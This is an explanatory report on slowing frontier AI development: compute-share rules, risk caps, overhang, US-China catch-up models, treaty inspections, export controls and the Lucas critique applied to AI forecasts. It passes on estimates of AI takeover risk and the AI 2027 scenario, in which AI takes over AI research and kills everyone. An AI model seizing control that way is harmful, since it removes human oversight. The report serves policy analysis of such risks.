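Anthropic is also testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on more capable successors, though it may use the model for safety work. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days and lets a qualified agency extend it. The wait would delay progress by less than its full length, because researchers could keep using older models. If the new model would make research 10% faster, a 90-day wait would delay progress by about eight days. If it would double the speed of research, the delay would be 45 days.

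### Four ways to slow the frontier

Longer slowdowns would probably require rules that apply to every leading developer. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes four kinds of rule for American companies.

The simplest slowdown is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers. Some progress would continue, because engineers would still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and companies might stockpile training data before the pause. The AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap while officials prepare something better.

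A less drastic rule would set minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then be paying for work that also benefited its competitors, so regulators wouldn't need to judge whether each experiment was really about safety.

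As an alternative to minimum shares, the AI Futures Project suggests restricting which models may help with AI research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies could still use their newest models for other work.

Its preferred long-term rule is a cap on risk. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would require the company to keep that chance below a limit. The company could then continue at full speed if it showed this was safe, or use a less efficient training method because it was easier to control.

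### How much time each rule adds, and when

The minimum shares are the easiest to quantify. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, which would raise capability research's effective share from 5% to 10%. If that share was 50% before the slowdown, and the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, the pace would fall to √(0.10/0.50), or 45% of what it was. Progress that used to take a year would then take 2.2 years.

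Research compute would keep growing after the cut. If a company's stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year, the 10% share left for research would match its original research compute after about 20 months. At that point, the company would still have only a fifth of the research compute it would have had without the rule.

Minimum shares cause most of their delay at relatively low capability levels, which the AI Futures Project considers a serious drawback. Suppose one step of progress takes ten weeks near the Automated Coder milestone, and an equal step later takes one week because AI researchers have become ten times as productive. Slowing progress to 45% of its pace adds about 12 weeks to the early step but only about 1.2 weeks to the later one, when the danger may be greatest and AI could help most with safety research.

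The nine-month rule adds more time at higher capability levels. On Kokotajlo's median trend for coding uplift, the newest models today make software engineers twice as fast, while nine-month-old models make them only about 1.3 times as fast. When the newest models make them 20 times as fast, nine-month-old models will make them about 6.5 times as fast. The real gap would be smaller, because the rule would also slow the improvement of new models.

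This means the rule would cause little delay if AI research never accelerates much. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, observes that opponents of the employees' letter want "fast" AI, but the progress they have in mind is not very fast. The AI Futures Project hopes that such people might accept the nine-month rule because they don't expect it to have much effect.

A full pause adds all its time at the capability level companies have reached when it starts. A risk cap could add time wherever the danger is greatest, but only if the assessors recognise that danger and set the limit well. In the AI Futures Project's example, going from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of an AI takeover. The project's target is a takeover risk of about 40%, which it translates into a limit of roughly 1% a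 month for each of three companies.

If the companies' risks are independent, that limit allows a total risk of 40% over about 17 months. If the slowdown stretched the same period to 30 months, the total would rise to about 60%. To keep it at 40%, regulators would have to lower the limit to about 0.6% a month. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that even 1% is enormous by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

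All its forecasters want aggressive pacing to begin by roughly the time of the Automated Coder, but they disagree about whether to begin immediately. Starting earlier would mainly delay the Automated Coder itself and add less time afterwards. But it would give regulators practice and avoid relying on a future government to act at the right moment.

### What if compute stopped growing?

A freeze on compute growth would work more gradually than cutting research's share, because laboratories would keep all the chips they already had. In one run of the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's settings, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 if compute keeps growing, but in 2039 if training and experiment compute stop growing at the start of 2027. The wait from 2027 grows from three years to twelve, so the average pace falls to about a quarter of what it would have been. Progress from the Automated Coder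 to superintelligence then takes well over five years instead of 16 months.

The factor of four comes roughly from halving the pace twice. About 70% of the growth in research effort comes from extra experiment compute, and the rest comes from people. Without extra experiment compute, methods would eventually improve at about 30% of their former rate, but it would take years to slow down that much, so over the twelve years they might average about half their former rate. Growth in training compute had supplied about half of the growth in effective compute, so losing that as well would halve the pace again.

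The delay depends heavily on when the freeze begins. In another run, compute stops growing at the start of 2029, and the Automated Coder arrives in March 2031, only about a year late, because there is little time left for the missing chips to matter. Kokotajlo's newer estimate for the Automated Coder is May 2028, 16 months after the start of 2027. If that is right, a 2027 freeze would probably delay it by closer to one year than nine. Most of the benefit would come after the Automated Coder arrives, since even the 2029 freeze stretches the step to superintelligence from 16 months to four years.

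### Overhang

Developers may recover some of the lost time once a slowdown ends. Overhang is the unused compute or ideas that build up during a pause and allow faster progress afterwards. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extreme cases. Suppose the leading ECI score rises 15 points a year, and every developer halts for six months:

- If progress resumes at the old rate, the score remains 7.5 points lower than it would have been, and every later milestone arrives six months late.
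- If developers catch up completely, the halt has no lasting effect on the score. Catching up within six months would mean progress at 30 points a year, twice the usual pace.

AI Impacts expects capability to recover only partly after a slowdown. Full recovery is unlikely because developers learn from each training run. A company that skipped a run of 10²⁷ operations would probably get less out of a later run ten times as large than if it had done both. It would also have missed the revenue, investment and recruits that a new model brings.

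Capability would recover more fully after a slowdown if the rule stopped only large training runs while chips became cheaper and researchers kept improving their methods. The recovery would be more abrupt if a court struck down the rule or it expired on a fixed date than if officials lifted it gradually. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei expects Anthropic's smaller research projects to make up for some but not all of its six-week delay.

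### Slowing down at the right time

Calero argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that an early pause can waste time even if developers never catch up. A pause's value depends on how long society spends in the "critical window", when AI is close enough to dangerous capabilities for preparation to be most effective. Suppose this window runs from 180 to 190 on the ECI. At 15 points a year, developers pass through it in eight months. A six-month halt at 170 would delay the window but not lengthen it. If developers were still catching up at 30 points a year when they entered the window, they would pass through it in only four months. Halving the original pace to 7.5 points a year inside the window would give people 16 months.

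Nobody knows exactly where such a window lies, so Calero prefers limits that officials can tighten or relax. A hard cap would limit each company's annual R&D compute, and a tax would rise steeply as the company approached the cap. A separate limit on individual training runs would keep a company from using its whole allowance on one huge model. Companies with approved safety plans could receive a higher cap. Calero also proposes a tax on the most capable deployed systems that would apply only if they start replacing workers too quickly.

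Calero's cap would hold R&D compute at a fixed amount until officials raised it, whereas a 5% share would grow with the company's supply of chips. The cap would therefore slow progress more, but it would also create more overhang. As chips and methods improved outside the cap, more companies could afford to exceed it and would gain more by doing so. A long slowdown might partly reduce this overhang by lowering demand for chips, which would slow hardware progress. If every company had the same cap, smaller ones could also catch up with the leaders.

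Calero still thinks a complete pause could be right if danger would appear without warning, or if preparation would take longer than a gradual slowdown allows.

Regulators would also have to choose what to measure. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. An agency could block a model that crossed a threshold without matching improvements in safety, but he doesn't say where to set the thresholds. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It is useful for tracking pretraining but could miss much of what models gain from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The AI Futures Project suggests an index like the ECI, plus private tests that companies can't practise for.

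Another approach is to change the hardware. The AI Futures Project wants engineers to prepare "inference-only retrofitting", which would modify data centres so that their chips could run finished models but not train new ones. Restricting communication between groups of chips might achieve this, because training requires thousands of chips to constantly exchange results. A commenter on the AI Impacts article guesses that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips to train but only about eight to run.

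Inference-only chips would let companies keep serving customers during a slowdown. The AI Futures Project thinks that without such preparation, an international pause might require countries to temporarily shut down most of their AI chips. But companies could still use inference-only chips for some research. They could run AI systems that do research, as well as the part of reinforcement learning in which a model makes many attempts to see which succeed, then do the training elsewhere.

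### Preparing without slowing down yet

The Institute for Progress recommends preparing for a slowdown without starting one, because it is unsure how much automated research will speed up AI progress or add to the risks. The government would set thresholds in advance and encourage a company to move chips and staff out of dangerous research only after the company crossed one.

The Institute's 23 recommendations are meant to be worthwhile even if the risks turn out to be small. They include a data centre designed so that outsiders can verify how its chips are used, and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. The Institute fears that an unprepared government would react to a crisis with crude measures such as a ban on data centres, which would also hold back useful AI.

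In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks. The measures they recommend would not delay AI by themselves, and some could speed it up, such as increasing the electricity supply and making data centres easier to build.

The AI Futures Project would go a little further and start with a trial in which companies devote 5% to 20% of their compute to published safety research. If companies were using half of their compute for capability research and took all of the safety compute from that half, the square-root rule implies that progress would slow by 5% to 23%. The slowdown would be smaller if companies counted safety research they were already doing, or if the published results helped them improve their models.

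### Objections to a slowdown

Slower progress could delay medical treatments and economic growth. Amodei, who supports slowing down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The Institute for Progress replies that a well-designed slowdown could spread the benefits of existing AI faster. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so requiring at least 70% would give customers at least 2.6 times as much compute. That would help people who can use today's models, but not those who need a discovery that requires a better model.

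Companies could also try to evade the rules by labeling research as customer service, splitting into several firms, or paying an outside company to generate training data and send it back. The AI Futures Project's proposal would ban purchases of AI-generated data and training on customers' data, and would place auditors inside the companies. Readers commenting on the proposal note that METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, so Anthropic could withdraw it just when an audit threatened to stop a training run. One suggests copying banking law, which gives examiners a right of entry that banks can't refuse. Another doubts that regulators could define when a model "finished training", which the nine-month rule depends on.

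The legal obstacles may be greater. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, although it accepts that some of its proposals may need Congress to act. A commenter argues that the two most likely existing laws are poorly suited to this. The Supreme Court has held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise peacetime tariffs, which suggests it would also resist other novel uses. The Defense Production Act exists to increase production, not to limit it. The commenter estimates that passing a new law and writing the regulations to carry it out would take four to six years. If work had begun in August 2026, enforcement would start between 2030 and 2032, while the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the arrival of the Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030.

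Another reader answers that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the September 11 attacks, and that officials have already pressured AI companies without a specific law. These are readers' arguments, not legal opinions. But even a sympathetic reader concludes that someone should draft the bill now so that Congress can act quickly after the next serious incident.

A government could also abuse the power to slow AI. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's essay devotes pages to controlling AI but none to controlling the officials who could shut it off. He also expects established companies to write the rules in their own favour. The AI Futures Project also worries that an official could punish a disfavoured company by exaggerating its risk, and that bias would be hard to prove. Compute limits that apply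 equally to every frontier company leave less room for favouritism, but they add less time at the capability levels where the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable.

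## What happens if one country slows down and another does not?

A slowdown in the United States would also slow Chinese developers, because part of their progress comes from American models, methods and chips. Many people instead expect Chinese developers to continue at their present speed and take the lead, since American pacing rules would not bind them. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that a government considering a slowdown needs to know how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be afterwards, which may differ a lot from the gap today.

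### How a follower gains from the leader

Chinese companies can learn from American models through distillation, which means training on those models' answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains that American developers now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, and that a follower can skip most of the trial and error by training on the solutions. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Because the examples came from DeepSeek's own model, the experiment shows how well distillation works but not how much Chinese companies have gained from American models.

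In September, Anthropic accused five Chinese competitors of collecting more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Alibaba allegedly accounted for 151 million exchanges and concentrated on software engineering and long tasks, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. Moonshot, another of the firms, denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that developers often use another company's model just to clean up data they already have, and judges the impact of the campaigns Anthropic had described earlier to be "very mixed".

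ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting" because followers benefit in other ways too. The term comes from cycling, where riders save energy by staying behind the leader. A company that waits a few months can buy the same datasets and training exercises far more cheaply, and it can read about successful methods, hire people who know them, or steal them. Even limited information helps. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Chinese companies also depend on American chips. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites Institute for Progress estimates that computing power rented abroad makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth.

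### Where the estimates come from

In December 2026, ChinaTalk combined the main estimates to examine how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI. It took its figure for the current gap from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models have trailed American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. ChinaTalk would add about two months, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. The UK's AI Security Institute, cited by NDTV, put leading Chinese open-weight models (those anyone can download) four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

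The other two figures come from the Institute for Progress. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese laboratories rent abroad. The Institute calculates from past trends that this should put the American laboratories 13 months ahead. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments, it estimates that distillation lets Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months.

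A 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months only if whatever drives capability grows 16-fold in 13 months, or about 13-fold a year. Compute alone grows much more slowly than that. The table uses growth rates from earlier sections to show how long the leader would take to grow 16-fold:

| What counts as growth | Growth per year | Value of a 16-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute alone | 4-fold | 24 months |
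| Training compute, with methods improving threefold | 12-fold | 13 months |
| Training compute, with methods improving tenfold | 40-fold | 9 months |

So the Institute's figure is plausible if it refers to effective compute. The Epoch index gives a similar answer. If each point takes 15% more compute, a 16-fold advantage equals about 20 points, or 16 months of progress at the recent pace. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that a tenfold advantage equals one to two years, which implies 14 to 29 months for a 16-fold advantage.

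But the 13-month figure assumes that Chinese laboratories always have methods as good as the Americans' and lack only chips. If they learn many of those methods from American companies, the gap would be 13 months without distillation, but longer without any American help. In the extreme case, where a follower's methods are as out of date as its models, it would be two years behind. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the gap. If methods improve tenfold a year, the compute advantage explains a gap of only nine months, so distillation can have closed little of it.

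ChinaTalk's two-month correction is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. If the true gap is nine months and the compute advantage is worth 13, all forms of drafting combined recover four months, not 6.5. ChinaTalk suspects the total is more than 6.5, but with a nine-month gap, that would require a compute advantage worth more than 15 months. All the estimates suggest that American progress helps Chinese developers, but they don't establish whether that help is worth four months or more than a year.

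### Slower development or later release

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of American restraint. The government could restrict what companies put into research, for instance by limiting their compute or their use of AI researchers. Or companies could develop models at full speed and hold each one back longer for safety tests.

Restricting compute shortens a lead less than proportionally, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last. If American laboratories gave up half their research compute, their advantage would fall from 16-fold to eightfold. At 13-fold growth a year, the lead this supports would fall from 13 months to just under ten. Giving up nine-tenths, as the AI Futures Project's 5% rule for capability research might require, would leave a 1.6-fold advantage, worth about two months. Distillation would shorten both leads further. ChinaTalk concludes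 that pacing would use up part of the American lead but probably not lose it. That seems reasonable for moderate cuts but much less certain for the strictest ones.

Delaying releases would deprive Chinese developers of new models to learn from. Suppose a Chinese laboratory matches each American model seven months after its release. If American companies hold every model for an extra six months, the Chinese laboratory falls 13 months behind the best model inside those companies, about as far behind as it would be using its own compute without distillation. The gap between the models on sale stays at seven months. A longer delay would not slow the Chinese laboratory any further, so its models would gain on the American models on sale and eventually overtake them.

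Delaying a release slows Chinese developers only if they still depend on released American models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects them to find ways around the safeguards. ChinaTalk adds that a company can hide its model's reasoning but not the code the model writes or the actions it takes on a customer's computer, and Chinese developers can test that code and train on what works. If the safeguards do succeed, a release delay would cost American companies sales without slowing their Chinese competitors much. A delay also would not slow AI research inside the American companies, so it is a poor substitute for pacing if the danger arises before release.

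### Catching a leader that has stopped

The seven-month gap measures how long ago American models reached the level of today's best Chinese models. A government considering a pause needs to know how long the follower would take to reach the leader's present level, which scaling01 calls the forward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. The AI Futures Project puts the current American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

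In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan builds this estimate into a model of a leader and a follower:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term represents everything that spreads from the leader, and δ is the share of the gap that this spread closes each month. Suppose the leader advances one unit a month and is six units ahead, and the follower keeps pace by gaining 0.2 units a month from its own research and 0.8 from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower still advances one unit in the first month. By the time it has closed half the gap, it gains only 0.4 units a month from the leader, so its total speed is 0.6, and this falls toward 0.2 as the rest of the gap closes. Closing a six-month gap therefore takes about 12 months.

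Gan worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's 12-month estimate to infer how much the follower gains from the leader, and did not measure it. For catching up to take 12 months, a follower four months behind must get 94% of its progress from the leader, and one eight months behind must get 58%. In Gan's full version, where research speeds up as AI improves, a follower six months behind gets 81%. If Chinese developers get less than that from American companies, they would catch up sooner.

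A leader that slows down instead of stopping can stay ahead if its research is at least as fast as the follower's own research would be at the same capability. In Gan's calibration, the leader can do this with just under 1% of its compute, because halving research compute slows research by less than a third. If the leader uses only 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. A leader using the bare minimum would stay ahead but have almost no time to react if the follower sped up.

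Gan also finds that rules which make American AI safer could make the world less safe. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% when both countries race. Setting minimum shares for customers and safety research, with 5% left for capability research, lowers it to 41%. A monthly cap on risk raises it to 97%, and a rule that AI research may use only older models raises it to 87%. These two rules slow the leader most at high capability levels, where the follower, which takes fewer precautions, can then catch up. This reverses the AI Futures Project's ranking, in which the risk cap is best. But Gan assumes a 75% risk for the leader alone, a follower that never slows down, and a danger that ends when either country finishes. If the follower's danger continues after the leader finishes, minimum shares reduce the risk only from 99% to 86%.

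### How long an agreement could last

If both countries paused, the visible gap between them would not change, but the follower could close it faster the longer the pause lasted, because both would keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. On that assumption, a follower that broke the agreement at the start would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. After a year of pausing it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The leader would have to detect the breach and restart its own research within that time.

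Inspections could deter cheating, but only if they cost less than each country gains from the agreement. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1.0 from a race and 3.2 from cheating successfully. A country caught cheating gets the race payoff of 1.0. If the chance of getting caught in time is 32%, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying.

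As the time a cheat needs to catch up shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep the same chance of detecting it. In the main example, these faster inspections cost more than the agreement is worth once a cheat could catch up in less than 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8, when its planned end at month 36 is too close for cheating to succeed. If they cost twice as much, there is no agreement. If restarting research takes two months, the 18.9 months falls to 10.9.

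Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspections for illustration, and acknowledges that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, so these dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those from the rest of the model, an agreement is workable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need 4.4 months to catch up, which is too little time for an agreement at the original cost of inspections.

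The claim that growing compute shortens the time to respond is more robust, because it doesn't depend on the payoffs. It implies that an agreement would last longer if it also limited the installation of new chips. Gan suggests another extension, in which both countries commit to the same safety research. This makes cooperation more valuable and moves the limit from month 18.9 to month 25.5. But even a workable agreement could be dangerous, because a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time at the minimum level of inspection.

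### The case for an agreement

The AI Futures Project proposes such an agreement in its 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Each country declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers train models only in audited clusters and make their research transparent. The pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example, so it would need cheaper inspections, limits on compute or other safeguards.

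The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could gain perhaps a year by slowing down alone, whereas an agreement could gain years or even decades. It also doubts that racing would protect the American lead, because American companies can't yet keep out foreign spies and China might obtain superhuman AI soon after they built it. If China refused to negotiate, the project would still favor starting with domestic rules. China might adopt similar rules for its own safety, and American companies could speed up again if China came close to overtaking them.

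Semafor compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics, self-interest and greed. It also notes that existing AI could support years of innovation and economic growth even if frontier development stopped. The AI Futures Project acknowledges another difficulty, that a long pause would build up a large overhang of compute.

### The case against restraint

Opponents of restraint argue that a small lead is not enough to allow it. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and that "every month counts". Amodei partly agrees. He supports pacing but thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, and he wants tighter controls on China to extend that lead.

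In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that nobody she asked in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough. She expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulation. She also thinks people exaggerate China's other advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but can't turn it into useful compute without advanced chips. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

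Qian's argument counters the claim that China is about to overtake the United States, but not Amodei's point that a pause longer than China's catch-up time would let it do so. Also, if American companies extend their lead by automating AI research, they speed up the AI development that pacing is meant to slow.

### What the two governments want

The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race". In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not halt AI development without losing its edge to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country must stay ahead, but he also wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they create. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, relayed both statements from Reuters reports in *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026).

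The same article quotes Chinese experts who told the state-run Global Times that American talk of slowing down is a way to contain China. One of them, Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would slow down, since each wants only the others to do so. These experts don't speak for the government. Its foreign minister has said that Beijing is speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation, according to a CNBC report cited by Semafor. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress about China's national programmes to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, education and government. A government with those priorities might be less inclined to race ahead during an American pause, but it would also have less reason to make concessions for a treaty about superintelligence.

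Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after a summit in September. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. Neither the channel nor the talks commit either country to slow down.

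### Export controls

Since then, the United States has tightened its controls on chips. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November covers overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some operators that already do this must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and officials will decide case by case. Mint reports that Congress is considering further restrictions. To encourage the use of Chinese alternatives, China has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 chip, which the United States allows companies to sell there.

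For China as a whole, the effect might be modest. If Chinese companies lost all the compute they rent abroad, the American advantage would grow from 16-fold to about 21-fold. The Institute for Progress estimates that this would add little more than a month to a 13-month lead. Ending smuggling as well would raise the advantage to about 29-fold and add nearly three months in total. Like compute restrictions on American companies, export controls therefore move the lead by only a few months even when they change compute by a large amount. Limiting what the follower gains from the leader may matter more. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, while halving the rate at which it gains from the leader lengthens it to 14.9.

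Individual companies could suffer much more. Moonshot rents its computing power for training and prefers overseas suppliers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that losing all access to computing power abroad could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or longer, according to The Business Times. Z.ai has delayed its GLM-5.5 model, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, and the new rule could push the release into 2027. Larger companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are believed to have stockpiles of Nvidia chips. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated that the overall gap could widen to about nine months, from between three and six.

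How long US export controls keep working depends partly on China's own chips. Z.ai and DeepSeek are building systems with Huawei's processors, and the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for showing whether such systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, Chinese companies will depend less on American chips, and Washington will have less influence over how fast they advance.

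## How should forecasts treat choices that have not yet been made?

A forecast of AI capabilities in 2030 depends on decisions that nobody has made yet, such as how much governments will restrict AI training in 2029 and how much investors will spend on chips that year. Some forecasters state their assumptions about these decisions. Forecasters who simply extend a past trend also make such assumptions, but they don't state them.

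### The conditions behind a fitted curve

Suppose the cost of a chip falls by 20% each time factories double the total number they have ever made, and that this total has been doubling every year. Someone who plots cost against date will see a 20% fall each year and project a 74% fall over the next six years. If the factories instead hold output at last year's level, the total will double only twice in that time, and the cost will fall by 36%. The trend holds only while output keeps growing, which a chart of cost against date doesn't show.

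AI trends depend on similar conditions. The Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, while the leading companies roughly tripled their spending on compute each year and no government capped the size of training runs. Extending this trend to 2030 assumes that those conditions, or equally favourable ones, will hold.

A model with explicit inputs reveals some of these conditions, but not all. Whitfill and colleagues let users change how much compute is available over time, but still assume that training and experiments keep their shares of it and that the computation a dollar buys will keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. A company short of chips might well change those shares, for instance by cutting experiments to protect its next big training run.

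### Lucas's critique

The economist Robert Lucas explained in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) why forecasts based on past behaviour can fail when policy changes. In his best-known example, past data showed that businesses produced more when prices were rising quickly, and some economists concluded that a government could raise output permanently by accepting more inflation.

Lucas's explanation starts with a supplier who sees the price of her own product rise but can't yet see what is happening to prices elsewhere. If customers want more of her product, she should make more of it. If all prices are rising together, she has no reason to. Since she can't tell which it is, she assumes a bit of both and produces slightly more. In simplified form:

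output = normal output + k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose output rises 0.5% above normal for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what suppliers expect. If they expect 2% and inflation turns out to be 4%, output rises 1% above normal. A government that sees this and keeps inflation at 4% will get the extra output only until suppliers come to expect 4%. After that, output is back to normal, with higher inflation.

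The slope k can also change, because in Lucas's model it depends on how much the general price level varies relative to individual product prices. If the two vary equally, suppliers treat half of any surprise as news about their own market. If the variance of the general price level triples, they treat only a quarter of it that way, and the same surprise raises output half as much. A government that tries to raise output through surprise inflation therefore weakens the effect if it makes inflation more erratic.

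According to the Lucas critique, the equations in a forecasting model change when policy changes, because they summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on the policies people expect. How much this mattered in practice is less clear. Keynesian economists doubted that shifting expectations explained why unemployment and inflation rose together in the 1970s.

For AI, the critique applies most directly to forecasts of what a new rule would do. The historical relationship between training compute and capability comes from a period when developers could buy as much compute as they could afford. A cap on the size of training runs would push developers towards methods that work well within the limit, so a forecaster who used the old relationship would overestimate how much the cap would delay capability growth. The forecaster could also underestimate the delay if investors expected more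 caps to follow and stopped funding new data centres.

How long people expect a rule to last can matter as much as the rule itself. Lucas analyzed a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. A company will buy now if it expects the credit to disappear next year, but has no reason to hurry if it expects the credit to be permanent. He calculated that a credit that typically lasts one year and then disappears for five would have about 4.5 times the effect found in standard estimates, which assumed a permanent credit. Chip controls give buyers a similar reason to hurry, which may be part of why large Chinese companies are believed to hold stockpiles of Nvidia chips. Likewise, a six-month pause on training would probably not stop an American company from taking delivery of chips, but a pause with no end date might.

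Lucas accepted that his argument seldom matters for short-term forecasts, because people usually take time to adapt. It also matters fairly little for AI forecasts covering the next year or so, because companies have already ordered most of the chips they will use in that time. Lucas also thought that economists could predict how people would respond to a stable rule that everyone understood, but not to a series of improvised decisions. On that reasoning, AI would be easier to forecast if a government published in advance its thresholds for slowing AI than if it reacted to each incident separately.

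Economists responded by building people's expectations into their simulations. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* did this for two existing models of the US economy. But policymakers also respond to events, and people try to anticipate those responses. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman therefore distinguished counterfactuals, which describe what would happen if a government adopted some policy, from forecasts, which describe what will happen and so require a view on whether the government will adopt it. Grossman proposed modelling the government's choice along with everyone else's.

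### Forecasts that change what people do

Companies sometimes make a forecast come true by planning around it. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. From the 1990s until the mid-2010s, his prediction, known as Moore's law, was partly a description of the semiconductor industry's own plans, because the industry published roadmaps that set out what each new generation of chips would require and when. Makers of lithography machines could then have them ready when chip makers needed them, and chip makers who expected their competitors to keep to the schedule had to do the same.

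Scaling laws have had a similar influence on AI. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's errors in predicting text fell smoothly as they increased its size, data and training compute. Developers could use the curve to estimate how well a larger model would predict text before paying to train it, which made large training runs seem less risky. OpenAI released GPT-3 that year, with more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Further spending extended the trend, which helped to justify still more spending. Investors still had to guess how much customers would pay for a model that made fewer errors, because the curve predicted only the errors.

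AI company leaders have an unusual advantage as forecasters, because they control some of what they forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, but only slightly. Things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. They also use such forecasts to raise money and recruit staff, so their forecasts may be accurate partly because they help bring about the predicted progress.

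A forecast can also prompt people to prevent what it describes. The AI Futures Project published its *AI 2027* scenario partly as a warning. In it, AI takes over AI research and, in one ending, kills everyone. If governments respond with restraint, the forecast will look wrong because people heeded it. But an official who believes that superhuman AI is two years away might want to get it first instead of stopping it. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian article based on reporting by The Guardian, notes that US Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI arms race with China.

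### Trends that outlasted large shocks

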